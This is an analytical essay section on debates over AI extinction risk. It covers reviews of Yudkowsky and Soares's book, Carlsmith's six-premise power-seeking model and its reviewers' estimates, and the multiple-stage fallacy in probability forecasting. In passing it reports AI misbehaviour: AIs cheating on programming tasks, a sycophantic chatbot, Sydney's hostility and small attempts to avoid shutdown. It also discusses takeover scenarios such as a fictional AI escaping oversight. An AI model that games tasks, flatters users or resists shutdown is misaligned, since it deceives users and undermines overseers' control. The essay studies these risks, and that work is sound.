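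Bensinger at first badly misread MacAskill's review as saying that governments should sit back and let companies race to superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he wanted society to have the option of slowing down, and that the current situation was crazy. Shlegeris thought the review had been clear enough, while Bensinger maintained that most readers would have missed how much the two sides agreed on. Christiano had avoided this problem in 2022 by listing 19 agreements before his first disagreement. A reviewer with only a few paragraphs tends to use them to criticize the book, and readers can easily mistake "not nearly certain" for "not very dangerous".

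Whether extinction is nearly certain matters less for policy than the book's title suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. The case for stopping doesn't require near-certainty that the next rung is fatal. Shlegeris would happily defend a book with the weaker thesis that survival is unclear and that developers should have to show an extremely low probability of extinction. Piper thinks Yudkowsky and Soares haven't proved that there is no time to wait, but she still wants governments to forbid superintelligence, because no company has the right to take that risk with other people's lives.

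## Two exchanges between reviewers and MIRI

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote long public answers to two reviews of the 2025 book. Clara Collier wrote the first review, which appeared in the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote the second. Collier replied to Harms in the comments, and Adelstein talked and exchanged emails with him.

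### Does the book need a fast takeoff?

Collier also worries about superintelligent AI, and she mostly objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is dangerous. Her main objection was that their conclusion depends on an intelligence explosion, or runaway AI self-improvement. This idea gets two sentences in the book's introduction. In the version of the review that Harms answered, she called the idea "load-bearing for everything that follows".

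In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms considered the book's main points, as summarized by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, and thought none of them depended on an intelligence explosion. He added that in the book's story about Sable, the AI becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control, and that the authors wrote it that way to show that they didn't need to assume an explosion. He also objected that smooth progress needn't be slow. AI 2027, a scenario by a group of forecasters, extends existing trends and still arrives at an intelligence explosion.

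Collier agreed in the comments that her wording had been inaccurate, but she kept the weaker claim that the book's story makes sense only if there is "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. The main passage of her published review now refers to "fast takeoff", and the remark about everything that follows is gone. The review also includes Yudkowsky's response that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and Collier's reply, "I disagree."

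The correction was valid, but it had a limited effect on the dispute. An intelligence explosion is only one way for AI to change suddenly, and Collier still thinks the authors need some sudden change to justify their certainty.

### What would count as a second shot

Collier also argued that if progress is continuous, people will get "more than one shot at the goal". Harms found this confusing. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers detect late. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, which would help, but they would still get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid.

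He then gave the strongest version of her argument he could, which was that researchers might be like video game players who practise on weak enemies before facing the final boss. He agreed that such practice would help, but said it was practice at an easier task. He wrote that the "it" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, and that nobody gets a second try at that.

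Collier replied that an AI capable of taking over the world can do so by definition, and that the open question is whether every misaligned superintelligence would have that capability. For example, an AI might need slow laboratory experiments to design a biological weapon, however intelligent it was, and the biologists she had spoken to were very sceptical that it could design one without them. Its success would also depend on how people and other AIs responded. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs surpass human experts but still can't take over by themselves.

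Her reply revealed a disagreement that hadn't come up in the first two rounds. The review had described "widespread agreement" among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be capable of world domination, so Harms had no reason to argue for a claim she seemed to accept. He agreed that this was probably where their most important differences lay, but said he wasn't suggesting they spend the time to work through them.

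Another commenter rejected the idea of a single dangerous "it". The commenter argued that if scientists kept improving genetically engineered humans, those people would gradually take over companies and governments without anyone ever building "the superhuman". AI could take over in the same way, the commenter said, with people correcting each version's mistakes in the next. One reply was that people could lose the ability to change course long before the takeover was complete, and with no clear warning. For instance, so much of the stock market already depends on AI that stopping is harder than it was five years earlier. The genetic analogy is a good objection to the idea that a single launch would be decisive, but it doesn't show that gradual mistakes would be reversible.

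### An argument about a fictional AI

Collier argued that the book relies on a sudden jump, citing Sable, which she said wakes up overnight with new abilities and a new desire to escape. A commenter thought it plausible that every sentence in one of her paragraphs about the story was false. For example, she had written that Sable develops "neuralese", a way of reasoning that people can't read, but in the book engineers build this into Sable.

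She accepted that she should have been more specific, but cited page 123, where Sable's thoughts develop into something like a different language. A third commenter thought the corrected version supported her argument just as well, because Sable's overseers still lose track of its thoughts after a sudden change. The first commenter later granted that Sable's ability to steer its own training was new in the story.

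None of this shows whether a real AI would change so suddenly, but it led to a better question, which is why developers have failed to control the AIs they already have. The commenter thought it was because the problem is hard, while Collier blamed most of the failures on companies' incentives or lack of effort. Someone else mentioned AIs that cheat on programming tasks, a fault that companies knew about before release and couldn't fix in time. Collier thought companies could solve this too if they made it a priority. In principle, outsiders could check that by looking at companies that did try hard.

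### The smaller objections

Harms called several of Collier's other claims misreadings. She had written that the authors expect the danger to come from a single AI, but he quoted a passage in which they imagine thousands. She had also written that they think studying current systems can't teach people anything. He replied that the book is full of examples from current systems and calls researchers who study the inside of AIs "heroes". Both corrections are convincing, although the second doesn't show whether the authors expect those lessons to be enough.

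He didn't answer two other points in her review. The first is that today's most capable AIs learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, so their goals may be less alien than the authors expect. The second is that the authors' replies on whether an AI would spare people all address objections that critics were already making in 2008. The first point matters more because it gives a reason to doubt step 2 of the book's argument, that an AI ends up with goals its developers didn't intend.

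Collier reported that more mainstream safety organisations thought the proposed limits on AI chips would "tank the global economy". Harms replied that giving up future gains from AI wouldn't make anyone poorer than they are now. But one commenter estimated that over 10% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depended on AI, and expected a market crash and perhaps a small recession. Another thought it fair to call the plan expensive but said the alternative was far more expensive.

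| Claim in the book | Collier's objection | Harms's answer | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence built with current methods is lethal | This depends on an intelligence explosion | None of the main points needs one | She withdrew the wording but still thinks the book needs a sudden change |
| People get one real test | Continuous progress gives them more | Weaker AIs are practice for the test | Open; they found a deeper disagreement about takeover and left it |
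| Everyone dies | The authors show only that everyone might | A short book can be right without proving its thesis | He agreed that it doesn't establish certainty |
| Current AIs already show alien motives | Their motives look human, and developers have made hostile behaviour rare | Nobody has solved alignment for current AIs | He admitted that he had answered a different claim |
| Governments should monitor AI chips | The policy would wreck the economy | It would only forgo future gains | Commenters disagreed about the cost |

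The fourth row concerns Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that became hostile and jealous in 2023. Harms had offered Collier a bet on whether alignment researchers would say that current AIs are aligned. A commenter pointed out that Collier had only called behaviour like Sydney's rare. Harms agreed and said he regretted letting his anger turn into "snark".

### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

In *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, Bentham's Bulldog lists five things that could prevent disaster and gives a probability for each, assuming that those earlier on the list have failed.

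1. People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
2. The ordinary training of AIs turns out to be enough to align them (70%).
3. Researchers find better methods that work (70%).
4. An AI does something so alarming that people shut the technology down (60%).
5. A misaligned superintelligence still can't kill or disempower everyone (20%).

A catastrophe requires all five to fail, so he multiplies the chances of failure: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%. This figure covers only misaligned AI. He puts the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%.

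He originally put the fifth probability at 30%, which gave a total of 2.3%. He lowered it after learning that an ordinary computer might soon be able to run an advanced AI, which would make such an AI harder to contain.

In the subtitle of his answer, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms wrote that the blogger "also gets the most important part right", meaning the blogger's alarm at his own estimate. The blogger calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he considers a 2.6% chance of catastrophe insane and compares humanity to passengers in a car driven by a ten-year-old. Harms wished more of his opponents would talk about the danger like this. He also praised the blogger for recognising that the book's main argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed, the point Harms had disputed with Collier.

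### Are the stages really separate?

Harms objects more generally that the blogger commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into stages may not adjust their estimates for the later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones went badly. They may also overlook other routes to the same event. And they tend to give every stage a moderate probability, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

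The blogger knew about the fallacy and believed he had avoided it, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier safeguards failed. Harms replied with an example in which the method has the opposite effect. Suppose someone divides the next hundred years into single years and, knowing little about any of them, gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each. Multiplying these cautious-sounding estimates implies a 63% chance of doom over the century.

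Harms's best evidence of an actual mistake concerns stage 3. The blogger's reasons for expecting better methods to work there include shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. Harms points out that ordinary training has already failed by this stage, so the blogger shouldn't count it as a source of hope again. He suggests merging stages 2 and 3 into one stage with a 91% chance of success. This wouldn't change the total, since two 30% chances of failure multiply to 9%, but someone asked directly whether alignment has a 91% chance of being solved might hesitate to say yes.

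The accusation of double counting is partly fair. Stage 2 covers only the training that companies would do anyway, so more careful training could still succeed at stage 3. But the blogger needs to explain why similar tools should have a 70% chance of working after failing at stage 2.

Harms has a similar complaint about stage 4. He argues that a shutdown before anyone builds a superintelligence already counts under stage 1, while a later one would require people to defeat the superintelligence. He lists five things that must go right, including people noticing the danger, acting together and keeping the technology banned. If each had an 80% chance, he says, all five would happen only about a third of the time. He is borrowing the blogger's arithmetic, apparently to tease him, but he has just criticised this method for making a catastrophe look too unlikely. If that criticism is right, the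 method can make a shutdown look too unlikely as well.

He also objects to treating a ban as evidence against the book, since its title is only a conditional and its authors want a ban. This objection matters more than Harms makes clear, because without stages 1 and 4, the blogger's own figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. That is far from near-certainty, but it is almost three times 2.6%. It is also above 5%. Harms considers any estimate of doom below 5% overconfident or uninformed if it assumes that someone builds superintelligence.

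Harms adds some routes to disaster that the five stages leave out or cover poorly. One hostile AI might hold humanity hostage with a biological weapon even if most other AIs were aligned, or people might gradually lose power to AIs that outcompete them.

### Is current training enough?

Stages 2 and 3 matter most to the total. The blogger's optimism about stage 2 comes mainly from how well current AIs behave. He compares reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AIs on human preferences, to rewarding a rat for some actions and shocking it for others.

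Harms replies that RLHF teaches an AI to please its raters, so if slaveholders had used it, their AI would have learned to argue for slavery. He also cites Sydney, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users as evidence that existing AIs aren't reliably nice.

In private, the blogger agreed that these AIs were better described as lacking agency (rarely pursuing goals of their own) than as nice. This is a significant concession because good behaviour in a passive system is weak evidence of how a system with ambitious plans would behave. His published review still calls existing models "nice and friendly".

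They also disagreed about comparing AI training to evolution. Natural selection made people like sex because it led to children, and the blogger asked which of an AI's behaviours corresponds to that. Harms listed several, including being polite, ending answers with a question and telling people what they want to hear. All of them can earn approval in training, and he thinks any of them could have bad results if an AI came to value it for its own sake. The blogger explained in private that he was thinking of people who check an AI as they train it, somewhat like animal breeders. Harms accepted that this was an important difference from evolution, but doubted that developers would anticipate enough new situations for it to save them.

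The blogger also argued that if ordinary training produced dangerous goals, AIs would already be considering a takeover in their written reasoning. Harms replied that training gives them no reward for such thoughts. He expects the first thoughts of takeover to sound benevolent, such as a wish to reach more people to help them. The blogger could fairly object that this makes the absence of obvious plotting uninformative. But Harms also predicted that AIs would first try to gain resources or avoid shutdown in small ways, and he cited examples.

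A commenter called 1a3orn then pointed out that the blogger had probably been using "RLHF" as shorthand for all current alignment methods, while Harms had spent much of the section attacking one technique. Harms added a note to his answer admitting that much of the section might "fall flat". Another commenter defended him, saying the blogger hadn't used the term consistently. Harms had also shown the blogger a paraphrase of the five stages that included "RLHF", and the blogger had approved it.

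| The blogger's claim | Harms's objection | Reply | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it (10%) | A ban would not refute the book | He meant at any time until the very distant future | They clarified the timescale |
| Ordinary training is enough (70%) | Human feedback rewards pleasing people | Existing AIs lack agency; a commenter says "RLHF" meant current methods in general | Each conceded something, but they still disagree about current methods |
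| Better methods work (70%) | He relies on tools that have already failed | Harms reports none | Open |
| A scare leads to a shutdown (60%) | Too much has to go right | A murder or lasting criminal enterprise by an AI might be alarming enough | Open |
| A superintelligence can't win (20%) | It would have money, human helpers and robots | These might still not be enough | Both accept some uncertainty |

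Yudkowsky had remarked on a podcast that people can't tell whether he or Christiano is right. The blogger dismissed the remark because he thought it was about takeoff speeds. Harms settled this smaller point by quoting the podcast, in which Yudkowsky is talking about his disagreement with Christiano over alignment. Yudkowsky argued that if people can't judge between two honest humans on that subject, they will struggle to judge the advice of an AI that might be lying.

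### What the later rounds changed

The participants were good at correcting mistakes they could check against a text, and fairly willing to admit them. The tone mostly improved as they went on. Harms told Collier that her reply had helped him understand her and made him happy. In his second answer he apologised for the sarcasm in his discussion of stage 4, though he left it in.

They made less progress on how likely a catastrophe is. Neither Harms nor Collier reported a new estimate, and the blogger's published figure is still 2.6%. He defended it in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), a debate released on 10 February. Shortly after recording it, the host wrote in a comment on Harms's answer that Harms had identified the problem with the stages better than he had.

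In both exchanges, the two sides ended up arguing about what the book was supposed to prove. Harms agreed with Collier that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that superintelligence would kill everyone. He thought she had read the authors as saying their conclusion was obvious, whereas he had read them as explaining why it was true. She answered that the degree of certainty affects what people should do. If doom is inevitable, their only option is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but if it is merely possible, they have to compare the risks of different plans.

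Harms took a similar position on the second review. He said that no single book on a controversial subject should leave a non-expert as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, and he told a commenter under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that he didn't think this one was meant to convince readers that its title was clearly true. Another commenter asked why the authors had then chosen that title. Harms's defence makes the book's lack of proof easier to excuse. But Collier and the blogger already accepted that the risk was serious and wanted to know why they should think it near-certain, and on Harms's account the book has little to offer them.

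Harms called the blogger overconfident because the blogger's estimate, 2.6%, is so close to zero. A commenter replied that most people judge confidence by how far an estimate departs from what they would have expected. For example, someone who gives an obscure blogger a 55% chance of becoming president in 2028 is wildly overconfident, although 55% is close to even odds. By that standard, Yudkowsky is the confident one, at least to anyone who starts out thinking that extinction is unlikely. Harms said it was a good point and that he would ask the blogger what he had meant.

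Another reader in the same thread had once asked Yudkowsky at a conference why his estimate was so high. Yudkowsky answered by talking about rockets, which the reader didn't think explained anything. After reading the book, the reader still couldn't explain why Yudkowsky was so much more confident than Christiano without making his reasons sound obviously bad.

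## Why agreement on items does not produce a shared probability of doom

Arithmetic was part of the problem for the reader who couldn't explain Yudkowsky's confidence. Two people can give the same verdict on every claim in a list, reason correctly from those verdicts, and still reach very different probabilities of catastrophe. That is how Christiano could concede 19 points and put the risk at about 20%.

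### The same verdicts, different totals

The numbers in these first examples are illustrations, and nobody in the dispute has proposed them.

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. One person marks "agree" for all six because she thinks each is 70% likely, given the ones before it. Another does the same because he puts each at 97%. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 12% chance that all six steps happen by her estimates and 83% by his. Verdicts are too coarse to show this difference, and adding "strongly agree" to the scale only partly helps. Steps at 90% and 99% might both be marked "strongly agree", but six at 90% give 53%, while six at 99% give 94%.

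People can also agree that an item is true but disagree about how serious it is, which is why the DeepMind team wished it had asked for a severity score. Severity can be expressed as the number by which an item multiplies the odds of catastrophe. That number is how much likelier the item is to be true in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose two people both start at a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and accept the same five items. If one multiplies the odds by 1.2 for each item and the other by 3, the first ends at 22% and the second at 96%. Item 20 on Yudkowsky's list, for instance, includes the claim that human raters make systematic errors. Raters would also make errors in a world where AI turns out well, so that claim alone should hardly change anyone's estimate.

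Dependence between the steps can matter just as much. Suppose one hidden factor, such as how hard alignment is, affects all six steps. Each step has a 97% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 43% chance if it is easy. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely would give each step 70% on its own. Multiplying those six estimates gives a 12% chance that all six steps happen, but the correct figure is 42%, the average of 83% if alignment is hard and less than 1% if it is easy.

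Multiplying six 70% chances to get 12% is wrong here because each step that happens is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the next step more likely. The second step has an 80% chance if the first has happened, and the sixth has a 96% chance if the first five have happened.

The structure of the argument also matters. Suppose humanity survives if any one of five independent hopes succeeds, and two people agree that each hope is unlikely. If the first person gives each hope a 20% chance, their probability of doom is 33%. If the second gives each a 5% chance, theirs is 77%. If the hopes all succeed or fail together, which was the weakness in Christiano's similar calculation, the first person's probability rises from 33% to 80%.

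The starting probability is also easy to overlook because it doesn't appear as an item. Someone who begins at 1 in 1,000, perhaps because most predictions of the end of the world have been wrong, and then accepts five items that each triple the odds, ends up at about 20%. Someone who begins at 1 in 10 and triples the odds for each of the same five items ends up at about 96%.

Readers who agree on every item can also reach different totals because of what the list leaves out. If the six-step route to catastrophe has a 12% chance and a reader knows of another, independent route with a 10% chance, her total is about 21%. She may also know of an unlisted safeguard, which would lower her total.

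### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published an estimate that shows most of these effects. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would let them do, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion.

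Open Philanthropy asked people to review the draft, and Carlsmith collected their replies that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), adding a few more in later years. Many reviewers gave their own probabilities for his premises.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Wallace | Anonymous engineer | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
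| 1. Such systems are feasible and affordable | 65% | 25% | 10% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 40% | 30% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 95% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 20% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
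| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | none given | 70% | 95% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% | 30% | 65% |

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. His six probabilities multiply to 5.1%.

He expected it to be very difficult to build an AI that would never seek power in any situation, but premise 3 only concerns the situations an AI meets once people use it. He gave that premise 40% because he thought ordinary testing would catch many problems first. He also gave 40% to premise 5, because a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control.

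Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed exactly with Carlsmith on premises 2, 3 and 4, including the difficulty of alignment, yet his overall probability of doom is a tenth of Carlsmith's. He thought it less likely that the technology would arrive in time, that the damage would grow into a takeover, and that a takeover would be catastrophic. Carlsmith's figures on these three points are higher by factors of only 2.6, 2 and 1.9, but together these multiply to almost 10.

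David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2% but agree on very little. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070. The engineer gave 90%, and was even more pessimistic about premise 3 than Daniel Kokotajlo, whose total was 65%. Almost all of the engineer's optimism comes from premise 4, where the engineer argues that early warnings would let people correct the problem before it did great damage. Replacing the engineer's 10% for premise 4 with Kokotajlo's 90% would raise the total from 2% to 20%. Anyone who wanted to change the engineer's mind would therefore know to argue about early warnings, which they could not tell from the 2% total alone.

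The full range was far wider than the table shows. David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or one in five million, mainly because he put premise 3 at 0.1% and premise 5 at 0.5%. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave more than 77%. Of the twelve reviewers who gave totals, six gave 2% or less and four gave 12% or more. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so they are not a representative sample. But they had all read the same long report, so ignorance of the argument can't explain the spread.

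DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah also tried the exercise, and wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% using his own numbers, which he chose without looking at Carlsmith's. He then decided his number for premise 4 was too low and moved to about 4%. He was a little more hopeful than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but called the difference between their views tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

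Carlsmith warned that his result was unstable. His central estimate ranged from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also regarded 5% as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for that.

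In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he changed. Doubling just one would have been enough, since raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% brings his original estimate to 10%.

Carlsmith's six premises don't settle the starting probability. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 means about 95% confidence that none will happen, and found this far too confident. The commenter thought the world looked like one where disaster happens unless some exciting surprise prevents it. Carlsmith treats disaster as something that requires six things to go wrong. They can accept the same facts about AI and still disagree about the probability of disaster, because they differ over which outcome needs explaining.

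### How one estimate went from 3.38% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, whose 17.42% estimate appeared at the start of this discussion, has published his inputs twice, so readers can see what changed. He judges 11 claims from Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates, each of which is a reason not to expect doom. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) gave a probability that each claim is true. He later changed the total, and the figure in the title, to 3.38%.

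| Claim | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| 5–6. People will spot and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% (50% at first) | 25% |
| 8. Aligning superintelligence is tractable | 20% | 20% |
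| 9. Once it is aligned, people will enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| 10. An unaligned superintelligence will spare people | 1% | 1% |
| 11. Predicting doom is bad reasoning | no figure | no figure |

Robins merged claims 5 and 6, on safe development and a manageable pace, into a single question. A year of rapid progress made him surer that AGI was coming. He lost some faith in claim 4 because AIs had become more intelligent and still did things they admitted were wrong. He became more hopeful about claims 5 and 6 because several alarming but limited incidents had made companies and officials pay attention.

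Together these changes raised his "inside view", his term for the probability based on the claims alone, only from 37.5% to 42.22%. His final estimate rose fivefold because he changed how he adjusted the inside view for other people's opinions.

In 2025 he had multiplied it by three discounts: 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had all failed, 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials didn't seem worried either. One reader noticed that these multiply to 0.09, so his answer could never exceed 9%, even if the claims themselves had made him certain of doom.

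By 2026 he had dropped two of the discounts. He decided that most failed prophecies came from cranks, while the warnings about AI come from leading researchers. He also called his old deference to developers and officials "incredibly politically naive". A reader who worked in government had advised him in 2025 to ignore the officials. He still trusted superforecasters more than himself, but less than before, partly because they had given only a 2.3% chance to an AI result at the International Mathematical Olympiad that was achieved in July 2025. He therefore averaged the two figures, giving theirs 60% of the weight and his own 40%.

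| | Old discounts | New average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 claims (37.5%) | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 2026 claims (42.2%) | 3.8% | 17.4% |

With his old discounts, the new verdicts would have moved Robins by less than half a point. Nearly everything that changed his mind concerned whom to trust, which none of the 11 claims is about, so a critic who answered them all in detail would have missed it. His earlier debate with Shapira had gone the same way. According to the summary in Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Robins revised these discounts near the end and jumped to 8%.

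The method of calculation makes a large difference even when every opinion stays the same. Robins called his discounts "Bayes factors", but a Bayes factor should multiply the odds, and he multiplied the probability. Multiplying the odds raises his 2025 result from 3.38% to 5.1%. In 2026 he said he could equally have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would have given about 4.9% instead of 17.42%. He acknowledged that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary.

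The structure of his argument is just as important. His published totals match a branching diagram in which a harmless, good or successfully aligned AI leads to safety only if people then enjoy peace (claim 9), and he gives a 20% chance that they don't. On that reading, about 33 of his 42 percentage points come from an AI that takes over and about 9 come from a future that goes badly anyway. Someone who put the same nine percentages into a single chain, where doom requires every claim to be false, would get 6.6%.

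### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate probabilities by multiplying stages like this. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

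Yudkowsky blames three mistakes, which Harms later saw in Bentham's Bulldog's estimate: people adjust too little for the earlier stages, overlook other routes, and prefer middling probabilities because high ones sound overconfident. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic has an obvious reason to keep listing stages.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, a more careful account of the same example, allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer mistake was to leave the last two stages at 50% each. A candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than he looked, just as five successful steps in the earlier illustration were strong evidence that the sixth would succeed. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* also argues that Silver's site had committed to a wrong path, and says Trump became recognisable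 as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016.

One bad forecast can't show that a method usually fails. Yudkowsky's only other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work, which Yudkowsky called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand the probability at which he would sign up. He thinks listing the steps is useful because it makes people consider what could go wrong.

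Commenters under Yudkowsky's post disagreed about the criticism. One, who had worked on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters multiplied stages all the time. Another complained that the name blurs two accusations, that someone made one of the three mistakes and that someone used stages at all, which lets a critic dismiss an estimate without identifying a mistake. A third defended part of the criticism. Kaufman had about 30 stages, and if nearly all of them went well, there would have to be some reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. That would raise the chances at most of the other stages, and few people could work out this effect for all 30.

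### Soares against Carlsmith

Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought it was much higher. He argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had presented his argument in both six-step and three-step versions, and 5% falls between the two results.

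Soares also tested himself. With three steps, his probabilities were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Using Carlsmith's six steps lowered his estimate to 69%, even though he knew about the problem and was looking for it.

Carlsmith's two versions agree much more closely, at 5.1% for six steps and 4.6% for three. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he says he tried to make his figures consistent across versions. He also thought Soares's charge was implausible for a list of three steps: dangerous AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons, so he saw nothing artificial in separating them.

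A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* showed that splitting an argument into conditions can become silly, since anyone can add more, such as that the vacuum of space hasn't decayed and destroyed the universe. If, out of modesty, we give each one no more than 99%, ten such conditions lower the total by about a tenth. The commenter merged Carlsmith's last three premises, which seemed sensible individually but didn't help as separate steps. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) puts 75% confidence in a set of claims, including the general claim that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages gives systematically low answers.

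Soares's more important objection was about which outcome gets the list of requirements. Carlsmith had also turned his argument round and asked how likely people were to avoid disaster, and got 95%. Soares pointed out that this was no check at all. In both versions, disaster needs everything to go wrong and survival needs only one thing to go right. He suggested a version with the requirements on the other side, in which people survive only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously in a competent way. Moderate figures of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival. (He said these weren't his own figures.)

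Eli Lifland raised a similar worry in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that asking how people avoid a catastrophe, instead of how they reach a state where one is extremely unlikely, may bias everybody's estimates downwards. The two questions differ because a civilisation that has escaped one dangerous AI may have to escape the next one too.

Carlsmith found the reversed version helpful but disputed its main assumption. He argued that nobody should be certain all three requirements are necessary, since people might survive with less than 20 years, or an only moderately competent field might solve an easy problem. This is the second of Yudkowsky's three mistakes, made in the opposite direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a related error, in which someone lists many separate routes to an outcome and slightly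 overrates each one. An imaginative pessimist could easily list ten independent routes to doom, and giving each a 10% chance makes the total chance of doom 65%.

### When multiplying stages works

Carlsmith's general answer was that some predictions do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. A forecaster has to judge how many separate requirements an argument has. If one underlying fact would drive several of them, that fact should be its own premise. In Silver's case, that premise might have been whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

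Carlsmith suggested three such facts for AI: whether takeoff is fast, whether civilisation is generally incompetent, and whether Yudkowsky is right about things in general. He saw less reason to connect the difficulty of alignment with the date of AGI, since neither obviously affects the other. The critics are right to expect some dependence between premises, but they would have to show how strong it is for each pair.

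Premises 4 and 5 are the clearest example. Soares thought very few AIs could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage without being able to kill everyone, so there would rarely be a disaster of the right size to learn from. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He called COVID a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and was willing to bet that it wouldn't even end the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before governments stopped it, there would be research bans and threats of war against anyone building something similar. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but doubted that it would happen.

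Carlsmith had already been considering raising his probability for premise 5, because a trillion-dollar disaster and a full takeover might occur together more often than he had assumed. Because he had split his 5% estimate into stages, Soares could explain why one stage made another more likely, and Carlsmith could see how that would change his total.

That is the strongest argument for stages, and it holds even if the product of their probabilities is badly wrong. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also uses them, matching its own claims to Carlsmith's premises and adding a separate claim that some AIs will know whether they are in training or in use. Readers can then weigh the evidence for one claim at a time. Similarly, Harms could check Bentham's Bulldog's estimate for double counting only because its stages were written out.

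The critics are right that the total deserves much less trust than the reasons. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but people are bad at supplying the probabilities. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, yet his overall estimate was 65%, and in his review he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. But the fallacy can't explain why Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed so much, because if the format alone determined their answers, all of them would have been near 1.6%.

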